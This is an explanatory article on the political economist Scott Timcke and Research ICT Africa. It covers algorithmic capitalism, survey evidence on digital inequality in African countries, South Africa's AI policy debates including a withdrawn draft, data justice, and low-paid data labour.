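# Scott Timcke on data justice and digital inequality in Africa

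## Who Scott Timcke is and what his work draws on

Scott Timcke is a political economist who writes about artificial intelligence, capitalism and democracy, increasingly in Africa. He has worked as a researcher at Research ICT Africa (RIA), a digital policy institute in Cape Town, and is a research associate of the University of Johannesburg's Centre for Social Change. His main claim about AI in Africa is that its gains and harms depend heavily on who can afford a usable connection and who owns the data and the machinery that processes it. In making this claim, he draws on a Marxist theory of digital technology that he first developed using American examples. Much of the African evidence comes from RIA, often from his colleagues' work rather than his own.

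### Career

Timcke studied African politics at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and then took a doctorate at Simon Fraser University in Canada. According to the CV in the Center for Advanced Internet Studies' *Dr. Scott Timcke*, he lectured in communication studies at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad from 2016 to 2019, became a research associate at the University of Johannesburg in 2020, and held fellowships at Leeds in 2021 and at the Center, in Germany, in 2022. His first book, *Capital, State, Empire* (2017), dealt with American surveillance and drone warfare. In Leeds University Centre for African Studies' *African Knowledges and Contemporary FinTech in Africa*, an interview from the end of his Leeds fellowship, he said that two books on American imperialism had left him wanting to know how the same international climate shaped Africa's prospects, "especially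 in the digital realm".

By February 2024 he was writing up RIA research. An undated Tech Policy Press biography, *Scott Timcke*, lists him as a senior research associate leading two RIA projects, one on information disorders such as misinformation and the other on AI risk and cybersecurity.

Whether Timcke still works at RIA is unclear. The latest dated evidence of his post there is Benton (2025), in *ACEPS*, which announced a talk at the University of Johannesburg on 22 October 2025 and introduced him as a senior researcher at RIA. Other descriptions leave RIA out. University of Cape Town's *Dr Scott Timcke* lists Johannesburg and some unnamed international research centres. Africa Is Country's *Scott Timcke*, an author page whose newest entry dates from July 2026, calls him a political theorist who is finishing a manuscript. These omissions are only weak evidence that he has left. The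 biography *Scott Timcke* on advaya, already online by May 2024, also leaves RIA out, though he had published on an RIA study only months earlier, and the profile on RIA's own site names no current post there.

He is a visiting research fellow at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, where he is drafting chapters of *AI and Democracy*, a book about how algorithmic systems change the everyday quality and material conditions of democratic life. Timcke (2023) described an early version of the problem in an essay for Transforming Society, a blog linked to his publisher. He argued that liberal democracy is always under strain because a propertied minority fears that the majority will vote to take its property, and so offers just enough welfare to prevent revolt. AI may add to the strain, since the people who build commercial models are under orders to return value to shareholders. He named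 criteria for judging whether an AI system serves democratic ends as a research priority, but did not yet supply them. He also complained at length about exaggerated claims for AI's abilities, but those complaints have held up less well than his point about shareholders, which applies however capable the models become.

### Algorithmic capitalism

Timcke sets out the theory behind his African work in *Algorithms and the End of Politics* (2021), a short book about the United States. He argues that a capitalist ruling class "has captured computational resources" and uses them to drive its own agenda. He adds that the effects are global because the American economy is so large.

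Timcke sees capitalism less as a system of markets than as a political order in which a wealthy minority controls the use of resources, largely out of public view. Datafication is the conversion of human practices into data a computer can process, as when a morning run becomes a location trace. Companies can then analyse this data for profit, and institutions can use it to oversee people. Because private owners hold the machines, the data and the code, Timcke expects automated decisions to favour profit when it conflicts with people's interests. When software sorts people, their place in the class or racial order also becomes harder to contest, because it looks like a technical result. He calls this "encoded subordination". The "end of politics" in the title is roughly the point at which a society stops arguing about how to organise property and power, which he calls the social question,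 and instead just measures and manages separate social problems.

His clearest example is the fitness app Strava, which in late 2017 released a world map of 700 million activities that its users had logged over two years. Security researchers used the map to identify secret military bases and patrol routes. Following the scholar Zeynep Tufekci, Timcke thinks it is wrong to blame the soldiers for not changing their privacy settings, because users could not reasonably have known what the pooled data would reveal. Individual consent therefore could not protect them. On this view, privacy is closer to a public good than to a consumer choice, and it needs rules on how companies collect, store and sell everyone's data.

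The phrase "algorithmic capitalism" is more prominent in Timcke's writing on Africa. He used it in an essay for the website of the *Review of African Political Economy*, which The Elephant republished in July 2021 as *Neocolonial Components of Algorithmic Capitalism in Africa Today*. He never formally defines it there, and only offers "informational or cybernetic capitalism" in brackets as an equivalent. Judging from the essay and the book, it means roughly an economy in which the owners of capital use data and automated decisions to profit from more and more of social life, while they keep the right to decide how the technology works. That right matters most to him. Writing about mobile lending in Kenya, he says the central issue is who holds "control rights", rather than access to the technology or its outcomes. These rights belong to a minority of shareholders, whose interests differ from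 those of the customers. He also grants that "there is nothing intrinsically exploitative about digital technology", so his complaint is about ownership, and a different form of ownership could in principle resolve it.

Timcke draws on Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, for the African side of the theory. Nkrumah argued in 1965 that European powers could give up formal rule and still keep control through finance, treaties, communications technology and cooperative local agents. He called this neocolonialism, and Timcke thinks the description fits foreign-backed digital platforms. Nkrumah's argument also explains Timcke's impatience with campaigns to "bring Africa online". Timcke says their promoters treat poor connectivity as a gap to be filled and ignore how it arose. He traces it to colonial governments, which built infrastructure for mines and settlers, and to the International Monetary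 Fund, which later imposed cuts to states' maintenance spending.

Reviewers of the 2021 book liked its argument more than the support for it. Del Nido (2021), in *Book Review*, found the first chapter, which contains the Strava case, "particularly strong and compelling". But he pointed out that algorithms go unmentioned for most of the book, and he thought words like "unfreedom" and "fascism" too vague for how heavily Timcke relies on them. Matheson, in *Timcke Scott (2021) Algorithms and the End of Politics*, thought Timcke had passed over better examples, such as predictive policing and the algorithmic screening of people who apply for social services. She also wanted the empirical detail of comparable books and said this one reads more like a manifesto. Timcke partly concedes this in advance when he writes that he is "interested more in method than content", and that getting the concepts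 right matters more than arguing over the accuracy of descriptions. That is a fair choice for a short work of theory, but it leaves the thesis largely untested.

The thesis contains two claims. The first, that a few companies own most of the important computing resources, is easy to accept. The second, that their owners act together as a class with a shared agenda, is much harder to show, and a sceptic could explain the same outcomes by ordinary competition between firms. Most of what Timcke says about Africa depends only on the first claim and the observation that the owners are mostly outside Africa.

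His third book, *The Political Economy of Fortune and Misfortune* (2023), is about how institutions can amplify good or bad luck until it widens social inequality, according to the publisher's description on The Portobello Bookshop's listing. This adds a moral claim to the earlier theory, which is that if institutions determine how much bad luck harms a person, then a society can change that harm and is responsible for it.

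### Research ICT Africa

Research ICT Africa (RIA), a non-profit that has studied digital policy and regulation for about two decades, does the measuring that the 2021 book leaves out. It runs After Access, a series of nationally representative surveys of digital access and use. It also advises governments and trains regulators.

Its donors include Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Swedish aid agency SIDA, the Open Society Foundation, Mozilla and the Shuttleworth Foundation, and it takes commissions from the World Bank, the African Development Bank and several UN agencies. The Gates Foundation committed $2,999,490 over 62 months, from October 2021 to about December 2026, for research and surveys on digital inclusion and inequality with a major focus on gender (*Research ICT Africa*, 2021).

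Funders have some influence on what Research ICT Africa (RIA) studies. Its *Africa Digital Policy* project, for example, began as a response to an IDRC call for regional think tanks on cyberpolicy. RIA's funding also fits awkwardly with Timcke's own writing. In the 2021 essay he attacked an elite "fintech-philanthropy-development complex", and the Gates Foundation files its RIA grant under headings that include "Inclusive Financial Systems". None of this shows that a donor ever changed a finding, and RIA puts its research in the public domain, which helps. Still, anyone who accepts Timcke's critique of philanthropy should apply it to RIA's evidence too.

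Research ICT Africa (RIA) gives its vision as "Digital equality and data justice in Africa". The digital divide is the gap between people who have access to digital technology and people who do not. For example, a farmer with a phone can look up the price of maize, while a neighbour without one has to take the trader's word for it. Digital inequality is broader and covers differences in access, device, cost, quality, skill and use, including differences among people who are already online. Two students may both count as internet users when one has a laptop and fibre at home and the other reads lecture notes on a phone until the prepaid data runs out. In *Data, AI and society* (March 2020), RIA claims that digital inequality can grow as more people connect, because the better-off gain more from being online. It calls this the digital inequality paradox.

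Data governance means the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, hold, share and use data. It covers, for example, whether a clinic may pass its patients' files to an insurer, though there may be no rules on this. Data justice is fairness in how people are represented in data, how they are treated because of it, and how its benefits and harms are shared. Suppose a lender scores applicants by their phone records and turns down a woman who has none of her own because she shares her brother's phone. She has a grievance even if the lender broke no rule. People who have never been online can have one too. RIA gives the example of refugees whose biometric data is registered by private firms, whether or not the refugees have ever connected to a network.

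The institute's clearest influence on policy is the AU Data Policy Framework, which the Executive Council of the African Union (AU) endorsed in February 2022. The Framework recommends that member states pass data protection laws, maintain independent authorities to enforce them, let data move across African borders with safeguards, and make personal data portable so that, for example, a gig worker can change platforms. It describes African states as having largely been "standard takers" in the forums that write global rules. The AU acknowledges financial and technical support from RIA and GIZ, the German development agency. RingCentral's speaker biography *Alison Gillwald* credits Gillwald, RIA's founding director, with leading the institute's technical assistance.

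The Framework also warns that, without intervention, datafication will worsen an already uneven spread of opportunities and harms, much as RIA had argued in 2020. But the AU also thanks people from the World Bank, the UN's trade body, the mobile operators' association and about ten other organisations, so it would be a mistake to treat the text as RIA's. The acknowledgements do not name Timcke. The Framework is not binding until governments write it into national law.

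RIA has also advised the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa. During South Africa's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, RIA served as a "knowledge partner", and Gillwald advised the presidency's task force on AI and data governance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alison Gillwald*. The governments asked for this advice, but it is harder to establish how much of it they took.

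The AU's second document in this area is the Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. Like the Framework, it is not legally binding. It encourages governments to build skills, datasets and computing capacity, attract investment, and guard against AI's risks.

Timcke's Marxism is in tension with this kind of work. In the 2021 book he criticises reformers who adjust how capitalism distributes its proceeds but leave ownership alone, and RIA mostly proposes such adjustments. The 2020 text, for example, suggests that regulated companies could hand over their historical data for public use instead of paying the levies meant to fund wider service. He seems aware of the tension, as the 2023 essay warns policy researchers that, despite their sympathy with people who own nothing, they may be entrenching the interests of those who own a great deal. He and RIA agree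 that connecting people is not enough, but they differ quite a bit on the remedy, at least on paper, so it matters who is named as a text's author.

### Who wrote what

Timcke is the sole author of the books of 2017, 2021 and 2023, and of the essays on neocolonialism (2021) and on AI and democracy (2023). He is also the credited author of *Focus on the democratic fundamentals*, a policy brief in Research ICT Africa's Just AI series. In it, he argues that African elections need political and institutional reform before AI tools can do them much good. Although the institute published the brief, it can also be taken as evidence of his own view.

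In *AI and the Future of Democracy in Africa*, Timcke and Hlomani (2024) presented an RIA study of whether AI would strengthen or endanger African democracies, and reported "no definitive answers". In July 2026, Timcke and Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh published an essay in the magazine Africa Is a Country on competing stories about Africa's AI future, from leapfrogging to a new round of extraction.

The rest is RIA's work. RIA had run the 2018 After Access surveys and described the digital inequality paradox by March 2020. According to his CV, Timcke was in Trinidad and then Johannesburg during those years. The 2020 text has no named author. RIA also made a submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in 2024. Timcke is not among the submission's named authors, so its positions are RIA's, whether or not he shares them.

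## Digital inequality and who can use AI

Timcke argues that the gains from AI depend on who can afford a usable connection. His evidence comes mostly from Research ICT Africa's After Access surveys. The last complete round ended in 2023, when few people in Africa had used a chatbot, so the results show who was in a position to use AI but not who went on to use it.

### How After Access works

RIA interviews people in person because phone companies know little about their customers. In most developing countries, over 90% of mobile users prepay (Gillwald and Mothobi 2019, *After Access 2018*). Operators count active SIM cards and report the totals to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, whose statistics feed the main global rankings. These totals can't be broken down by sex, schooling or income. They also don't show how many people have phones, because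 one person can have several SIM cards, and at least one Ghanaian respondent had eight. In the ITU's 2016 figures, South Africa had 142 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while 84% of the adults in RIA's survey owned a phone.

In Gillwald and Mothobi's comparison, the official figures for internet use are higher than the survey's in five countries, lower in four and the same in Kenya. This pattern is less consistent than the upward bias they describe.

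The 2017–18 round covered Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. The 2022–23 round added Ethiopia and dropped Lesotho, Mozambique, Rwanda and Senegal, leaving seven countries. AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), a set of slides on Research ICT Africa's (RIA) results for the African School on Internet Governance, describes the later design. Interviewers visited at least 1,000 households in each country and randomly selected one person over fifteen from each household. They asked about the household and about that person's access and use. A separate survey covered at least 499 businesses per country with no more than ten employees, which RIA calls informal businesses. Interviewers found these businesses through the people they had just interviewed and by walking a random route through the same area.

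A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of at least three percentage points, and more for a subgroup such as rural women, so small changes between rounds are weak evidence of real change. The average share of adults online (28% in the earlier round and 38% in the later one) is not comparable between rounds either, because the list of countries changed.

### Who is online

In 2017–18, South Africa was the only surveyed country with more than half its population online, at 53%. Lesotho, Senegal and Nigeria had about 30%, Ghana and Kenya 26%, Tanzania and Uganda about 15%, and Mozambique and Rwanda about 10%. The gap between men and women ranged from 12% in South Africa to 60% in Rwanda. The urban–rural gap was usually wider, at 34% in South Africa and 84% in Tanzania. Mothobi and Gillwald (2018) report in *Lagging ICT adoption in South Africa reflects social and economic inequalities* that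 South Africans who were online earned more than R7,167 a month (presumably on average).

The reasons people gave for being offline differed by country. In Mozambique, 76% of offline people said they could not afford a device that connects to the internet, as did 64% in Tanzania. About four in ten in Ghana and Nigeria did not know what the internet was. Only 15% of offline South Africans said the service itself cost too much.

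Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the Pandemic* (2024) reports that internet access in South Africa had reached 70% by 2022, though the same summary also gives 75% without explaining the difference. Income, age and education were the main influences on access there. More than half of adults in Nigeria, Uganda and Ethiopia were still offline. Research ICT Africa's Nigerian report of the same name found that over two-thirds of adults did not own a smartphone.

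Skills had become a bigger part of the explanation. In the later round, 48% of respondents lacked the skills to use the internet or were unaware of it. Not knowing how to use the internet was the main barrier in South Africa, Nigeria and Ethiopia, while in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda it was the lack of a device. Among people already online, the cost of data was the main limit on use in every country. But cheap data does not guarantee access. In late 2024 a gigabyte cost about $0.55 in Ethiopia and $0.62 in Nigeria, among the lowest prices in Africa, yet RIA had found most adults offline in both countries.

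### Does inequality grow as more people connect?

Research ICT Africa's digital inequality paradox is that inequality grows as more people connect. In its submission to the Global Digital Compact, the organisation calls this an "empirical observation" and adds that advanced technologies widen the gap when they are introduced where access to basic ones is patchy. Voice calls and text messages offer much the same thing to everyone who has a phone, but what people get from the internet depends on their device, connection and skills. AI would then widen these differences further.

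The simplest test is whether gaps in access have grown. The AfriSIG figures below show how much men's access exceeded women's and urban access exceeded rural. They appear to be percentages of the lower rate, since some are above 100%.

| Country | Men over women: 2012 | 2018 | 2022 | Urban over rural: 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 91% | 41% | 27% | 78% | 76% | 42% |
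| Kenya | 60% | 36% | 23% | −1% | 146% | 58% |
| South Africa | 36% | 16% | 2% | 57% | 45% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 59% | 54% | 40% | 74% | 75% |
| Uganda | 116% | 29% | 57% | 125% | 148% | 110% |
| Ethiopia | 106% | – | 52% | 289% | – | 167% |

(The slides print 0% for Ethiopia in 2018. RIA did not list Ethiopia among the countries of that round, so the zeros probably stand for missing data.)

Most of these gaps shrank between 2012 and 2022. They narrowed steadily in Ghana and South Africa as access spread, contrary to what the paradox would suggest. Nigeria is the clearest exception, because both of its gaps grew. Uganda's gender gap nearly doubled after 2018 but stayed well below its 2012 level.

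A relative gap can shrink while the difference in percentage points grows. If women's access rises from 5% to 40% and men's from 10% to 60%, the relative gap halves, but the difference grows from 5 points to 20. In South Africa, assuming equal numbers of men and women, the figures imply that the difference between them fell from about 8 points in the earlier round to between 1 and 2 points in the later one.

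RIA could fairly reply that the paradox is mostly about what people do once they are online, where the surveys do find inequality. Almost everyone online used social media in 2022, but 19% of men and 15% of women did online work, and 29% of men and 22% of women used government services. South Africa had nearly closed its gender gap in access, yet Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the pandemic* (2024), a longer summary of the South African results, reports significant gender gaps in the uses that bring economic benefits. These results from a single round show inequality persisting after access evens out, but proving that it grows would take the same measure of use in successive rounds, and ideally data on what people earned from that use.

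The paradox fits better when applied to the quality of connections. In *Access to broadband in South Africa*, Mthembu uses official household surveys to show that the share of South African households with some internet access rose from 20% in 2010 to over 80% in 2024. But only a fifth had broadband at home in 2024. The share was under 5% among the poorest 40% of households and around 60% among the richest tenth. Fixed broadband subscriptions had almost doubled since 2015. If richer households took most of the new subscriptions, as these figures suggest, the gap in home broadband widened while the gap in basic access narrowed.

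Afrobarometer, a survey network independent of RIA, also found mixed results, as the title of its *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) indicates. RIA's phrase "empirical observation" is thus too strong as a general statement. Basic access has become more equal in most of the countries RIA has tracked, and whether economic use has become less equal is still an open question.

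### From network coverage to AI use in South Africa

No single survey covers every step from network coverage to chatbot use in South Africa, so the table below combines several sources. The network coverage figure comes from the ITU, and the phone ownership and internet use figures come from RIA. The smartphone figure comes from *Internet access is unequal in South Africa’s economic powerhouse* (Hamann, 2026), which analyses a 2023/24 survey of 13,795 people in Gauteng, the country's most populous province. The last row is a Microsoft estimate reported by iAfrica. The rows differ in date and in whom they count, so the losses between rows are only approximate.

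| Step | Out of 100 | Lost since previous step | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives within reach of a 4G network | 98 | 2 | Whole population, 2022 |
| Owns a mobile phone | 92 | 6 | Adults, 2022 |
| Has a working smartphone in the household | 85 | 7 | Gauteng respondents, 2023/24 |
| Uses the internet | 70 | 15 | Adults, 2022 |
| Used a generative AI tool that quarter | 23 | 47 | Working-age population, early 2026 |

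Gaps in coverage account for very little of the loss. By far the largest drop occurs among people who are already online, although some of them may not want a chatbot. RIA's summaries do not say how many of the 70 go online regularly. Home broadband is a rough proxy because it lets people stay online without watching a prepaid balance, and only about one household in five has it.

Estimates of AI use vary a lot with whom researchers count. Microsoft uses data from standalone tools such as ChatGPT, according to Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent*. Its estimates therefore probably miss people who use AI inside a search engine or another app. *AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions* (Malinga, 2026) reports that Google and Ipsos found 70% of South African adults had ever used a chatbot, but their poll was online and so excluded people without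 internet access. If 70% of adults were online and 70% of those had tried a chatbot, the true figure would be about half of all adults. By Microsoft's measure, South Africa still leads the continent, ahead of Namibia and Botswana at about 15% and Nigeria at 10%.

Hamann's Gauteng findings show that averages hide large differences in internet access. Although 85% of respondents had a smartphone in the household, only 46% had home internet. The share with home internet was 20% in the lowest income bracket and over 80% in the top ones, and 39% among black African respondents against 86% among white respondents. A quarter of those with a computer or tablet at home had no home internet. Hamann considers smartphones limited for remote work and online learning, and mobile data expensive. These results fit RIA's claim that being online is only the start. They also cast some doubt on the idea that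 coverage no longer matters, because private companies lay fibre where they are sure of demand, and some poor areas never get it.

AI that works over an ordinary phone call could avoid several of the barriers in the table. It could in principle reach the 92 in 100 South Africans who own a phone, and it would be easier to use for people who do not know how to use the internet. The effect could be larger in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Uganda, where basic phones are still the most common. But someone would have to pay for the calls, and the system would have to understand the caller's language. Asking a question by phone is also much more limited than running a business with AI on a laptop. Voice services would weaken the claim that people without internet access gain nothing from AI, but they would do little about unequal quality of access.

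### The critique of South Africa's AI framework

Timcke, Zara Schroeder and Drew Haller applied this evidence to policy in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, which comments on the government's first outline of an AI policy. The communications department published that outline, the Framework, in August 2024. A reprint on the Press Council's website gives the wrong year, dating the outline to the third quarter of 2025, although the reprint itself was online by June 2025.

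The authors praise the Framework's commitment to evidence. Their main objection, which they do not set out formally, amounts to this:

1. The government wants AI to create public value, including for disadvantaged communities.
2. To widen access, the Framework calls for more internet coverage but neglects affordability.
3. After Access shows that affordability is one of the largest obstacles to using the internet, and so to using AI.
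4. More coverage will therefore leave many people unable to use AI, and its gains will go mainly to those already well connected.

Coverage figures support the second step, since a mobile network already reaches nearly everyone. The third step is true, but the obstacles differ between people who are offline and those already online. Offline South Africans in the 2022 survey round most often named a lack of skills, whereas the price of data mainly held back people who were already online. Cheaper data alone would therefore help existing users most, and getting the rest online would also take affordable devices and training. Timcke and colleagues call for spending on skills but emphasise affordability. The conclusion follows only for benefits that require people to use AI themselves. A patient could benefit from a clinic's software without owning a phone, and such systems could also harm people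 who are missing from the data behind them.

They also criticise the Framework on market concentration. They want the government to help startups adopt AI while preventing monopolies, because some technology firms have an advantage from holding more data. They add that firms based mainly in the United States, Europe and China control the hardware, and propose trade agreements to secure long-term access to it. This remedy is mild for Timcke, who elsewhere treats ownership as the central problem, since a trade agreement would give South Africa more reliable access to the hardware without changing who owns it.

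Making data cheaper can also conflict with reducing market concentration. In March 2020 South Africa's Competition Commission made the two dominant operators, MTN and Vodacom, cut their prices. RIA found that the cuts took away smaller companies' competitive advantage and strengthened the two operators.

### The withdrawn draft

Officials intended the Framework to lead to a full policy or an AI Act. The cabinet approved a draft policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The news outlet News24 then discovered that the draft cited academic sources that did not exist, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April. An audit for Fourie's *Putting AI to work for South Africans* (2026) found that at least eight of 67 references were invented. The cabinet approved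 the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal official, ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported.

The rewrite is running late. In October, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the new draft was due before the cabinet by March 2027 and that the public could comment only after that. In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, while the parliamentary committee considered a proposal for a separate AI Act, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). More than two years after the Framework, South Africa still has no AI policy, and nobody outside government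 can yet check whether the new draft deals with affordability.

### The case for putting adoption first

Johan Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, wrote his note for the Bureau for Economic Research just after the withdrawal of the draft AI policy. He thinks the next policy should focus on getting South Africans to use AI. In his view, the economic gains come from wide use, along with the skills and reorganisation that make it productive, and most of the value goes to users. The draft proposed eight new public bodies, and he would halve that number. He doubts that the state could supervise AI well, and the draft's invented references reinforced his doubts. He also cites research suggesting that a regulator without enough capacity can open more cases without reducing harm.

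Fourie's evidence that adoption is already widespread comes from people who are much better connected than average. In the Bureau's survey, 95% of managers used AI in their working week, but the whole sample was 358 registered users of its website. Over 90% of unemployed respondents used AI, but there were only twelve of them. A second survey covered credit-card users earning more than R100,000 a year. Fourie acknowledges that richer and better-educated people are overrepresented in the samples and that national figures will be lower. The surveys therefore cannot be used to determine who is left out, which is Timcke's question.

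The two sides agree on more than their emphasis suggests. Fourie's programme begins with cheap bandwidth and home internet connections, and he complains that the withdrawn draft made no binding commitment to either. He also wants the Competition Commission to examine access to cloud computing and processing power. They disagree about what else the state should do and when. Fourie would add rules and institutions slowly, after measuring results, while Timcke and his co-authors want the policy to include safeguards against exploitation and monopoly from the start.

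Fourie's point that users get most of the value strengthens the case for equal access, because people who cannot use AI then miss most of the benefit. The American research he cites also found that this value varies widely among users. On average they would have wanted $124.50 to give up generative AI for a month, but the median was $11.40. A small group evidently gets far more out of it than the typical user, much as RIA says of the internet. But the median had more than tripled in eight months, so the typical user was catching up in relative terms.

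Fourie and RIA both call for regular national measurement, and RIA has begun to collect the missing data. In its 2026 survey round, RIA asks people how often they use AI, what they use it for, how competent they feel and how they expect it to affect jobs (Research ICT Africa, *After Access surveys*, 2026). It is also recording occupation for the first time. By June, interviewers had finished in Kenya but were still working in Rwanda, and RIA promised to release the data later in the year. South Africa is not in this round, so the results cannot resolve the debate about that country's policy.

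## Data justice and who gains or loses from AI

AI also affects people who never use it. A lender can use software to turn down a trader who doesn't know the software exists, and a company can profit from people's records without giving them anything in return. RIA treats these effects as matters of data justice. Timcke writes more about extraction and ownership in his own texts, though his position and RIA's overlap a lot.

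### From privacy to data justice

Scholars began writing about data justice around 2014, mostly because they found privacy law too narrow. *A Primer on Data and Social Justice* (Howson and Gillwald, 2022) traces the idea to Johnson, who argued in 2014 that unequal power over data leads to coercion and extraction, and called for "information justice". In 2016, Lina Dencik and colleagues wanted to widen a debate about privacy and security to include activists' concerns.

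RIA builds on the definition in Linnet Taylor's *What is data justice?* (2017), which covers fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated. Taylor's idea has three pillars. The first, "(in)visibility", covers both the need to appear in data, for example so that planners know a village lacks a clinic, and the wish to stay out of it. The second, "(dis)engagement with technology", covers access to digital services and the freedom to refuse them. The third, antidiscrimination, means protection from unfair treatment based on data.

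Taylor's definition does not mention money. In their primer for the Global Partnership on AI, Howson and Gillwald add that the ownership and economic value of data should be spread fairly within and between countries. This brings Research ICT Africa (RIA) much closer to Timcke. RIA's *From data protection to data justice*, a concept note from the same year, warns that AI's benefits and harms will become more uneven unless governments regulate both data and algorithms. The primer explains why in more detail.

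Howson and Gillwald use menstrual-tracking apps to show the limits of privacy law. Suppose an app's owner sells one user's records, and the buyer works out that she has ended a pregnancy. A privacy law can require her consent to the sale, entitle her to have the records deleted and let her seek compensation. But the company could also study a million users, learn which shopping habits tend to go with pregnancy, and sell that pattern without names. A buyer can apply the pattern to women who never installed the app and have no records there to delete. A strict law may still apply once the buyer makes a guess about an identifiable woman, but it probably won't stop the company from making and selling the pattern, and it doesn't give the users a share of the proceeds. Howson and Gillwald think the focus on personal data has even helped a few firms build up huge private stores of non-personal data.

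They propose rights for communities as well as individuals. People would have a right to benefit from data they helped produce, avoid harm from it, and take part in governing it. They would also have a right to fair representation in data, including a right to remain invisible.

RIA's latest version is the Just AI Framework of Inquiry, launched in October 2025. Chetty and Sey's *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry* sets out nine lines of questioning for people who design or regulate AI, on subjects including structural inequality, data justice, democratic governance and the environment. Researchers have since applied the framework in eighteen papers on topics such as biometrics and health data, according to Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings* (2026). Such questions can improve a policy debate, but they do not settle what to do when the answers conflict. RIA is more specific in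 *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026), where it calls for communities to own the datasets made from their languages and to share in the benefits.

### Who is missing from the data

The case for sharing benefits has four steps, and Timcke did not write all of them.

| Step | Whose argument it is |
|---|---|
| People who are offline leave little trace in the data that platforms collect | RIA |
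| Systems built on that data serve them worse but may still judge them | RIA; Timcke and his co-authors discuss the judging |
| People who are online supply data and labour, and most of the profit goes elsewhere | Timcke and RIA |
| Rules must therefore share out benefits as well as prevent misuse | RIA, and Timcke in joint work; alone, he stresses ownership |

In its submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, Research ICT Africa (RIA) argues that people without online banking, remote work or digital businesses are missing from platforms' data, and that automated decisions then discriminate against them. Given how many adults RIA's surveys found offline, this group could be very large.

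Howson and Gillwald point out that governments record people who have never been online, for example when they use public services, and that these records may end up in digital systems. "Invisible" is therefore too strong a word for these people, who can be absent from the data that trained a system and still be subject to its decisions.

Some of the people an AI system serves badly are also online. If a face-recognition system learns from too few pictures of black women, it will make more mistakes about them, including those with fibre internet at home. Howson and Gillwald rely on 2018 research for this example, so it is good evidence of how the problem arises but weak evidence of how large it is in the systems African governments now buy.

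Collecting more data about the people who are missing is an obvious remedy, but it can also mean more surveillance of the poor. De Souza and Martin (2021) see no clear account of how to widen access to the benefits of data without also increasing discrimination and imbalances of power. RIA's answer is the right to remain invisible, but a family that needs a grant can hardly refuse to register for one. RIA's household surveys suggest a partial solution, because a government can learn from them what poor people lack without giving lenders anyone's file. This works for planning, but not for systems that have to make decisions about individuals.

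### Data, labour and profit

Timcke argues the third step most often. In *The Political Economy of African AI*, Timcke, Makumbirofa and colleagues (2024) write that large technology companies exploit "the unpaid labour of their users" and sell the resulting data, and that they also exploit poorly paid online workers in developing countries. RIA published this primer after a seminar series that Timcke led for its staff.

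Whether users' activity counts as labour is disputed, since people post and search for their own purposes and get a free service in return. It is easier to show that the platforms' owners are mostly outside Africa. Howson and Gillwald cite UN figures from 2019 in which companies in China and the United States made up 90% of the market value of the 70 largest platforms, while companies in Africa and Latin America together made up 1%. These figures do not measure how much of that value came from African data. The amount may be small, because advertisers pay less to reach people with less to spend.

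This makes it hard to decide what anyone is owed. A dataset of a million people loses almost none of its value when one person withdraws her records, so on that measure her share is close to nothing, even though there would be no dataset if everyone withdrew. Howson and Gillwald accept this point and use it to argue against individual ownership, since a person can do very little with her own data even when the law says it is hers. They favour collective benefits. RIA's submission suggests, for instance, making companies open some of their data for public planning after six months of commercial use. Makumbirofa (2025), in *Leveraging economic policy for equitable and just AI in Africa*, recommends taxing digital platforms.

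Governments can tax a platform's profits without pricing anyone's data, but they can easily tax the wrong people. RIA says Uganda's badly designed digital taxes reduced both internet use and tax revenue.

Timcke's most specific evidence concerns paid work. In 2025 he and Zara Schroeder wrote a policy brief, *Power, Politics, and Economics – AI, Africa and the G20*, for Media20 (M20), a civil society initiative alongside the G20. Timcke summarised its argument in *African media must follow the money and treat AI as a story*, for the South African news site Daily Maverick. He wrote that African workers earn $1 to $3 an hour labelling images for products such as self-driving cars, while the more profitable parts of the industry stay closed to them. He calls this digital extraction and compares it to the export of raw materials.

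Timcke's article gives no source for the pay figure. Research ICT Africa's *Why African media oversight of AI matters for the G20* repeats it from the brief, again without a source. Neither text identifies the employers, countries or years, or makes clear whether the amount is before or after deductions. The figure can therefore serve as an illustration of low pay, but not as an average for African data workers.

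A defender of these jobs would reply that low pay can still beat the local alternatives. At 40 hours a week, $1 to $3 an hour comes to about $170 to $520 a month, and how good that is depends a lot on the country. RIA itself accepts in its submission that platforms can bring work to people whom ordinary labour markets exclude. Many workers may well be better off with the job than without it, but the advertised rate is a poor guide to what they receive. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* contains reports of forced unpaid overtime and withheld wages. One former content moderator described reading up to 700 sexually explicit and violent texts a day. Subcontractors employ many such workers, which makes it hard to hold the technology company responsible.

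Better numbers would help both sides. T20 South Africa's *T20 L20 Outcomes Statement* (2025) records an agreement that think tanks, unions and researchers should collect comparative evidence on AI's effects on labour and study "data extraction without benefit-sharing". The agenda is sensible, and it suggests that much of the case still needs measuring.

### What the M20 brief proposed

Timcke and Schroeder asked the G20 to require algorithmic impact assessments when governments use AI. An impact assessment is a study of whom a system could harm and how, ideally done before the system is used. They also wanted funding for news organisations to build expertise in AI governance, support for AI tools in African languages, and benchmarks for press freedom. Under their proposals, governments that use disinformation laws against journalists would face sanctions.

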